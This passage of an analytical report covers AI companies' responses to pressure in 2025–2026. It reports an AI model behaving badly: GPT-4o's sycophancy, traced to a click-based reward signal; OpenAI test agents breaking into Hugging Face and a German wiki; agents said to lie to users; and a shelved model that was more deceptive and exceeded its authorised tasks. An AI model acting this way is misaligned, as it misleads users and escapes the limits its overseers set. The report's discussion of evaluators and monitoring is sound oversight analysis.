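Anthropic also worked hard to stay useful to the rest of the government. In April it briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and gave government partners access to it. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. News reports at the time suggested that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, was already deploying Mythos. Judge Lin thought it odd for the government to seek help from a company it considered an intolerable security risk.

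Anthropic's refusal to give up either limit is harder to reconcile with its reasons for dropping the promise to pause. It had argued in February that stopping alone was unwise if less careful competitors carried on. The same argument applied to the military limits, since other companies were willing to accept the department's terms, and the department moved its work elsewhere. The refusal probably affected who supplied the military more than what the military could do with AI.

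What Anthropic stood to lose may explain part of the difference. The military contracts were a small share of its business, whereas a long pause could have made it lose its place among the leading companies. But Amodei was risking much more than those contracts when he refused Hegseth's terms on 26 February, and he couldn't know that a judge would suspend the wider ban a month later.

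## ChatGPT's users, bereaved families and state prosecutors against OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to its own contract with the Department of Defense just as the government was cutting Anthropic off, and some ChatGPT users deleted the app in protest. Users had already objected strongly when the company removed a model they were attached to, and families had sued over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and delusions. State attorneys general later sued too.

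| Pressure | What people wanted | What OpenAI did | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints about an update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | Less flattery | Withdrew the update | Three days after full release |
| Revolt over GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | The old model back | Restored it for paying users | Less than a day |
| The Raine family's lawsuit, August 2025 | Damages, parental controls, age checks, audits | Introduced parental controls, then software that estimates age | About one month, then up to five |
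| Boycott over the Pentagon contract, February 2026 | No such deal with the military | Promised to amend the contract | A few days |
| Lawsuits by Florida in June 2026 and eight other states in October | Penalties and court-ordered changes | Launched a version for teenagers in August | Unclear, since work on teen safety began earlier |

OpenAI responded much faster to its users than to the families. This doesn't prove that it cared more about the users, because restoring an old model is far easier than building a system that can tell a child from an adult.

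### GPT-4o and the users who missed it

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. In late April 2025 it released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

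OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to how the company trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

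Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' clicks give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. (These numbers are invented.) The total score depends on how much weight each signal gets:

main signal weighted at 80%: honest = 7.4, flattering = 5.8

main signal weighted at 50%: honest = 6.5, flattering = 7.0

At 80%, training favours honesty. At 50% it favours flattery, although nobody at the company has decided that flattery is good.

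OpenAI could have caught this before the release. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked fine, none of the required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The full release was on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It also promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the model did well in user trials.

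When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It restored GPT-4o within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026) reports that some had become attached to the model's people-pleasing style. Others wanted more time to move creative work to the new model.

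These customers were in effect asking for a less safe product. OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o. A later version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, The Decoder reported. OpenAI published these figures itself, and they cover sensitive conversations rather than typical ones.

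Most of the people who wanted GPT-4o back probably weren't thinking about safety. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a novel can reasonably prefer a warm one, and isn't at risk if a stranger becomes dependent on it. The novelist may also threaten to cancel a subscription, while the stranger may not realise anything is wrong. A company guided by customer complaints will therefore tend to hear more about chatbots being cold than about users becoming dependent on them.

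OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over their tone. With more than 900 million weekly users, 0.1% could be around 900,000 people. Only ChatGPT's subscribers, who numbered about 50 million, could choose GPT-4o, so nearly 2% of them may still have been using it. These estimates are rough because they apply a daily percentage to a weekly number of users. According to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), some users were attached enough to build their own versions before the model disappeared.

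### The Raine family's lawsuit

On 26 August 2025, the Raines sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. They alleged that ChatGPT had advised him on how to kill himself. Their lawsuit also accused OpenAI of rushing out GPT-4o in 2024 at the expense of users' safety, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Less than three weeks before the lawsuit, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying customers, who had objected to losing it.

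ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* lists the changes the family wanted in addition to damages. OpenAI later made some of those changes.

| The Raines' demand | OpenAI's closest response |
| --- | --- |
| Parental controls for minors | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Age verification for every user | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18, in most markets by late January 2026 |
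| An automatic end to conversations about suicide or self-harm | A plan to pass some sensitive conversations to a more careful model |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Reviews by outside experts, without the independent monitor the family wanted |

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about suicide and mental distress. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that broke the company's rules. OpenAI also said it would soon introduce parental controls.

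A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that within a month parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if ChatGPT detected acute distress. The company also planned to send some distressed users' conversations to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through an answer and follows safety rules more consistently. It would do this whichever model the user had selected, so someone who had insisted on keeping GPT-4o could still get a safer model in a crisis.

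The lawsuit probably sped up this work rather than starting it. OpenAI said it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year, and it had already introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Designing and testing parental controls from scratch in a month would also have been difficult. But the company committed to a date only after the family sued. It had another reason to hurry, because it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its conversion that autumn, and it promised them it would keep reducing the risks to teenagers.

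More lawsuits followed. A Wisconsin man who sued on his own behalf blamed OpenAI's "deliberate design choices" and sought safeguards for other users as well as damages (Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial, 2025, published by Tech Justice Law). Another family alleged that ChatGPT had told their teenage son it was safe to take a combination of drugs that killed him. By February 2026 a court had coordinated some of the mental health cases into one California proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, saying that early court filings often leave out important circumstances.

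OpenAI took longer to address the weakness in long conversations. In May 2026, almost nine months after acknowledging the problem, the company described changes that helped ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

### The states go to court

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. It also claims that OpenAI raised its valuation from about $17 billion to over $850 billion by exploiting its users, though rapid revenue growth could also explain the rise. Florida sought civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*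 (2026).

Eleven days later, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). A subpoena demands information but doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona had Republican attorneys general. The states alleged that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

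The states relied on consumer protection laws, which may make their cases easier to win than the families'. A bereaved family generally has to show that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death, while a state that sues over deception can concentrate on whether OpenAI misled people about the product's safety. OpenAI's admissions about flattery and long conversations could help the states, which would be unfortunate because it would penalize the company for being fairly open about its mistakes.

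The eight states wanted changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also asked for restrictions on developing self-improving AI unless OpenAI could show that the AI shared human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Beyond protecting teenagers, the states were worried about OpenAI's AI agents, which they said had hacked into other companies and lied to users.

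Altman had recently told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted the remark when she announced her lawsuit and said, "we refuse to accept that" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for all AI companies rather than just one. Its main evidence was ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August. Users get this version automatically if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if the software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it restricts content about suicide, self-harm and sex, and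 helps with homework without simply supplying the answers.

AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that every incident in the states' lawsuits may have happened before this launch. That would weaken the case for a court order to change the product, but OpenAI could still have to pay for past harm. The states doubted that the new version was any safer. Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of technology, had found that some of that version's protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did.

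OpenAI also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but some could still be heavy users. If 95% of teenagers used it for 10 minutes a day and 5% for 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes. The heavy users would be the ones having the long conversations in which OpenAI's safeguards are least reliable. A more useful statistic would be how many teenagers use ChatGPT for more than an hour a day.

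### The boycott over the Pentagon contract

OpenAI announced on Friday 27 February 2026 that it would supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the government moved against Anthropic for refusing its terms. A campaign to cancel ChatGPT spread online. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that US removals of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher on 28 February than the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

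Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT uninstalls skyrocket 295% following DOD deal* (2026) said the uninstall rate was usually 9% and "now sits at 295 per cent". Both figures are percentage changes in the number of uninstalls from one day to the next, not shares of ChatGPT's users.

The 9% baseline is also strange. If removals had grown by 9% every day for 30 days, they would have increased thirteenfold. They more likely fluctuated. If removals rise by 50% one day and fall by a third the next, they end up where they started, but the average daily change is about 8%. Sensor Tower provides a better comparison. Average daily removals from 28 February to 3 March were 200% higher than in the previous 30 days, which means they tripled.

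Sensor Tower didn't publish the number of removals, so it's unclear how many people this was. Suppose that 50 million Americans had the app and that 0.1% of them removed it on an ordinary day:

ordinary removals = 50 million × 0.1% = 50,000 a day

removals during the boycott = 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 a day

extra removals over four days = 4 × 100,000 = 400,000, or 0.8% of users

If 0.5% of users removed the app on an ordinary day, the same percentage rise would mean losing an extra 4% of users. A large percentage rise from a low rate can still mean few removals, so nobody can tell how many users the app lost without knowing the usual rate.

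Figures for actual use suggest a small effect. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but some of that was probably the normal weekend lull. Compared with the previous week, the number was down only 2%. Visits to ChatGPT's US website on Sunday were 17% lower than a week earlier, but the comparison date Sensor Tower gives is a Monday, so this larger fall may also be partly a weekend effect.

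App removals are an imperfect measure of the boycott. Some people who deleted the app may rarely have used it, and others may have kept paying, because deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription. Organisers can count pledges to leave, but those aren't cancellations either. Angry reviews are even weaker evidence. ChatGPT received over 5,000 one-star reviews on 2 March, very few compared with the 250.5 million daily mobile app users reported in ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*.

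Claude gained much more in percentage terms. Its US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger, so Claude's would have grown by 60% if only 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched.

Not all of Claude's rise was due to the Pentagon dispute. The app ranked 124th on 28 January and was already in the twenties by 22 February, five days before the government acted. But the last 20 or so places are much harder to climb than the first 100, and the jump in downloads coincided closely with the news.

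Altman soon conceded that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said OpenAI would amend the contract to bar the military from using its AI for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He also urged the government to reverse its "very bad decision" about Anthropic. He called the announcement opportunistic and poorly executed, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Acknowledges Mistakes in Military Contract Announcement*.

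The public reaction very likely contributed to the amendment, since Altman announced it while apologising for how he had handled the deal. But the boycotters got a concession that required little of OpenAI. The company kept the contract, and the promise as Altman described it doesn't protect people who aren't US citizens.

### Did users or investors leave?

OpenAI's own user numbers show no lasting loss.

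| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| 27 February 2026 | More than 900 million |
| 31 March 2026 | More than 900 million |
| 28 July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion in all |

The July figure comes from The Information and the September one from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026). These numbers are too rough to rule out a moderate loss of users. If five million people had left in March and never returned, OpenAI could still have reported "more than 900 million" at the start and end of the month.

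ChatGPT's user growth slowed around the time of the boycott, from 29% in the six months before it to about 11% in the next five. However, OpenAI had already missed its target of a billion users when the boycott began. The Information reported that ChatGPT was approaching that number seven months after the target date, which puts the target at around the end of 2025. CTV News attributes the delay to stronger competition. Some of that competition came from Claude, so the boycott may have made an existing problem slightly worse.

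The funding round that OpenAI completed on 31 March is even weaker evidence than it first appears. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, only a month after the boycott began. But most of the deal was older than the boycott. On 27 February, the day before removals surged, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) had already announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The final price was the same:

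$852 billion − $122 billion = $730 billion

Only the last $12 billion, about a tenth of the round, could reflect what investors thought after the boycott started. Those investors accepted the earlier price, which suggests that they weren't very worried, though they might have paid more without the boycott. Most of the financing had been in the works for months, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon also made $35 billion of its investment conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, so OpenAI didn't receive all of the money at once.

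These investors had known about the Raine lawsuit for months and invested anyway. The states' lawsuits came later, so the March valuation can't show how investors reacted to them.

The lawsuits could eventually cost OpenAI far more than the boycott. In March OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month, with more than 40% coming from businesses and less than $1.2 billion from consumers. If 1% of subscribers had cancelled, it would have lost at most about $12 million a month, or 0.6% of its revenue. By comparison, Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over harm to young people on its social networks. A settlement of that size would equal nine months of OpenAI's revenue at the March rate, or about 2% of its valuation.

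Meta's settlement covered nearly every state, so nine states would probably get much less from OpenAI, though the 42 states behind the June subpoena could still sue. Meta also had to change its products. For OpenAI, an order to keep teenagers off ChatGPT or to stop developing self-improving models might matter more than the money.

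## OpenAI's safety disputes and postponed flotation in 2026

In June 2026, while the states were still investigating ChatGPT, OpenAI confidentially filed for a flotation. A company planning to sell shares to the public has good reasons to avoid scandal and to keep releasing products. Over the next six months, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model and let outsiders check its safety work. It also dismissed three safety researchers and reorganised the staff who assess its most dangerous models. During the same period, it postponed the flotation until 2027.

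### The Hugging Face incident and its consequences

In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity", and that its agents had targeted the Australian government twice.

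OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed it. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents.

Officials reacted within about two months. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility. Around the end of the month the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks. Bonta's officials could already question OpenAI's senior managers every quarter under the agreement that let the company convert, so their answers may not have satisfied him.

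There is no sign that customers left. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue grew by 20% from June to July, and revenue from businesses by 32% (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By August annualised revenue was about $40 billion, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025. Most of that growth came from GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* (龙). These figures are weak evidence that customers didn't care about the incidents, because a popular new model was attracting business at the same time and many of the incidents became public only in late August or afterwards.

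### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause severe or catastrophic harm, and worked on ways to prevent it. On 15 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI denied the report three days later. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

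Both accounts describe senior staff who are each responsible for one kind of danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The accounts differ mostly on whether that arrangement still counts as a team. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to studying the safety of AI systems that can improve themselves.

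Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain should have it if everyone reports to her, but one executive with many other duties can't examine a model as closely as a team could. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change, saying that safety work should be more deeply integrated into model development.

Brockman's argument has some support from outside the company. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident arose well before the model reached its final version, so testing only that version could not have caught it. Safety staff who work alongside developers may notice such problems sooner than a separate team would, but may find it harder to tell close colleagues that a model is too dangerous to continue with.

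It's hard to say whether the reorganisation favoured speed. Constantin's original article described it as streamlining before a flotation, but OpenAI reorganised nearly five times in 2026, and most of those changes weren't about safety. The departures of several people who worked on safety and ethics, including Johannes Heidecke, Josh Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, are more worrying. One insider told the Financial Times that people inside the company feared it wasn't ready.

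### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's clearest decision in favour of safety was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

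Stopping the release was both cautious and in OpenAI's own interest. The company was already warning dozens of organisations about its agents, and a model that exceeded its instructions could have caused another incident. Businesses also don't want to pay for an agent that lies about its work. The decision shows that test results could lead OpenAI to stop a release, but it would have been better evidence of the company's priorities if the model had been dangerous only to people who weren't its customers.

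OpenAI hasn't published what the decision cost. The delay was probably short, because the company released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have added $4 billion to annualised revenue, a tenth of the August total, and that GPT-6.2 Astra added the same amount six weeks later:

lost revenue = $4 billion × 6 ÷ 52 = $0.46 billion

The cost was about 0.05% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March. It would be larger if customers had signed long contracts with a rival in those six weeks. In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so these costs could recur.

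### Three researchers lose their jobs

In the same week that OpenAI's decision to shelve its flotation became public, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to independently audit the incident, but gave it and another group, Redwood Research, only six days of access. Critics complained that METR had too little time and information.

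OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three dismissed safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

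The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, which The Information had reported on 1 September. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and feared that the company would use their case to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access.

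Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it hadn't.

OpenAI and Korbak could both be telling the truth. An employee whose job is to talk to an auditor can still pass on something he has no permission to share. Bloomberg reported that some of the information at issue concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company can reasonably restrict such details because thieves could misuse them, but an auditor investigating how AI agents misused computer systems might need to know how those systems work. Outsiders would need to see what Korbak sent and the rules he was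 working under to judge whether he deserved to lose his job.

Wang's case seems to have had little to do with METR, judging by the reason she says OpenAI gave her. That is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply wanted to punish people for talking to auditors. But the company could have avoided much of the suspicion by giving the people it dismissed its reasons in writing.

After the dismissals, Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, and promised to demand an explanation. A lawyer quoted by Nolan thought that no whistleblower law would protect disclosures to a private safety group.

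The decision didn't obviously speed up any product. If the researchers are right, it favoured secrecy, which could still harm safety by making their former colleagues more reluctant to raise problems. Thousands of employees at Google in 2018 and hundreds at OpenAI in 2023 got what they wanted by acting together, but three people acting alone had much less power.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

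On 12 September, a few weeks before the dismissals, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, while traditional evaluators usually test a nearly finished model shortly before its release.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known.

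| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must know before others have substantive talks | Not specified |
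| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, with limits on what staff reveal in conversation | A public report, but nothing on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, set in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions |

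*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes at length from Anthropic's announcement, which sets out the terms for METR. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks. That comparison is too generous, because a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

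At OpenAI, the restrictions on conversations could matter a great deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only after finding the gap in the logs or getting OpenAI's confirmation. Otherwise, it could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and readers would learn very little.

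Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

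Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly acknowledges that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's and that OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests. But Transluce takes no payment, will publish a list of what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, and will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee should therefore see any findings that OpenAI keeps from the public.

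METR's agreement with OpenAI looks more ambitious. METR can study the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire instead studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Under Anthropic's conditions, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates, and a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI would have a similar conflict of interest. However, Goodfire turned the offer down.

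Anthropic's written terms are better, but they haven't always been better in practice. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, which is much broader than the "narrow" categories the company had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The assessment may have run under separate terms, or the categories may be wider than they sound.

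METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Its report alarmed people who worry about AI building its own successors, and some called for new regulation. The report came out in the same month as Anthropic's flotation, so Anthropic had a strong reason to want it delayed, but did not or could not delay it. Readers can learn METR's opinion from the report, but they have to trust its judgement because they can't check the evidence.

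OpenAI and Anthropic could probably both end these arrangements fairly easily. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce will expire unless OpenAI agrees to renew them, although it and Transluce intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027. Transluce's published terms don't specify who can end the pilot early. Anthropic's arrangement is meant to be indefinite, but METR's team depends on laptops and offices that Anthropic could take back. The main deterrent for both companies is that the evaluators could say publicly what had happened.

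### Did the controversies open the doors?

The dismissals can't have caused OpenAI's decision to embed evaluators, because Altman promised it almost three weeks before the dismissals became public. Apollo wrote on 29 September that it had already spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

The Hugging Face incident is a much more plausible cause. Apollo's preparations began around the time of the incident or soon after, and Altman made his promise while the details were alarming the whole field. Apollo had also worked with OpenAI on earlier studies, and METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports over the past year, so OpenAI and Anthropic already had relationships to build on. Without the incident, they might have expanded outside access more slowly.

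Competition probably mattered too, since Altman matched Anthropic's pledge almost immediately. This is some evidence for Dario Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which companies copy their rivals' safety practices. But OpenAI's version was weaker than Anthropic's. In September Apollo had argued that meaningful testing required the same access as an employee, but in November it accepted considerably less from OpenAI.

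By then OpenAI was describing the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was backing away from that promise, but he was pleased that evaluators were involved at all and thought OpenAI had chosen them well.

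It's unclear whether the dismissals affected the terms. The rules about which employees may talk to assessors, and what assessors may do with the answers, address the same problem Korbak says he was dismissed over. OpenAI could have written them because of his case, or because any company's lawyers would want such rules before letting outsiders in. The researchers' worst fear, that OpenAI would stop working with METR, didn't come true. They also feared that access would be narrower, and they were partly right, at least compared with what Altman had promised.

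### Why OpenAI put off its flotation

On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that concerns about safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public", as Estrada reports. He ruled out a flotation in 2026 and said that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together. Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic that week.

The order of events makes it unlikely that safety was the original reason.

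| Date in 2026 | News about the flotation |
| --- | --- |
| June | OpenAI files confidentially |
| 26 June | Bloomberg reports that OpenAI may wait until 2027 |
| July | (The Hugging Face incident) |
| 15 August | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has moved the flotation to 2027 |
| 11 September | Altman rules out 2026 and mentions safety |
| 1 December | OpenAI reportedly expects to list in the first half of 2027 |

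OpenAI was already considering delaying its flotation before its models attacked Hugging Face. The reason reported in June was price. Altman had rejected an earlier flotation at a lower valuation because he wanted $1 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. 钛媒体's *OpenAI 倾向于等到 2027 年再上市* instead attributed the timing to volatile markets and OpenAI's unusual structure.

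Market conditions alone do not explain the postponement well. SpaceX's flotation that same month was heavily oversubscribed, and Anthropic raised even more in November despite a weak market. OpenAI could very likely have sold shares in 2026, but perhaps not at the price it wanted.

Anthropic's flotation also suggests that public fear of AI did not rule out a listing. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, not OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies. But OpenAI's agents had caused more of the known incidents, and the company faced more lawsuits because of ChatGPT, so its managers would have faced harder questions from investors.

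Altman's remark could mean that he wanted OpenAI to be free to slow down without thousands of new shareholders watching every quarter's results, or that he thought frightened investors would pay less. In the second case, the delay would be a commercial decision influenced by safety news, rather than a sacrifice for safety. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, thought the fears were valid but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns.

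OpenAI faced immediate concerns about revenue and management turnover. Anthropic had overtaken it in annualised revenue, though the two companies count revenue differently. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, resigned in August after less than a year. The former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had also left, and Fidji Simo, widely seen as Altman's deputy, had become a part-time adviser after sick leave. Such departures can make a flotation harder, because a company normally introduces its managers to investors beforehand.

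Some investors told the Financial Times they were worried about the turnover and a lack of focus. One investor with a large stake thought it was normal to sort out an organisation before going public, and said some people had left for health reasons. This is weak reassurance, because that investor would lose money if others became more pessimistic about the company.

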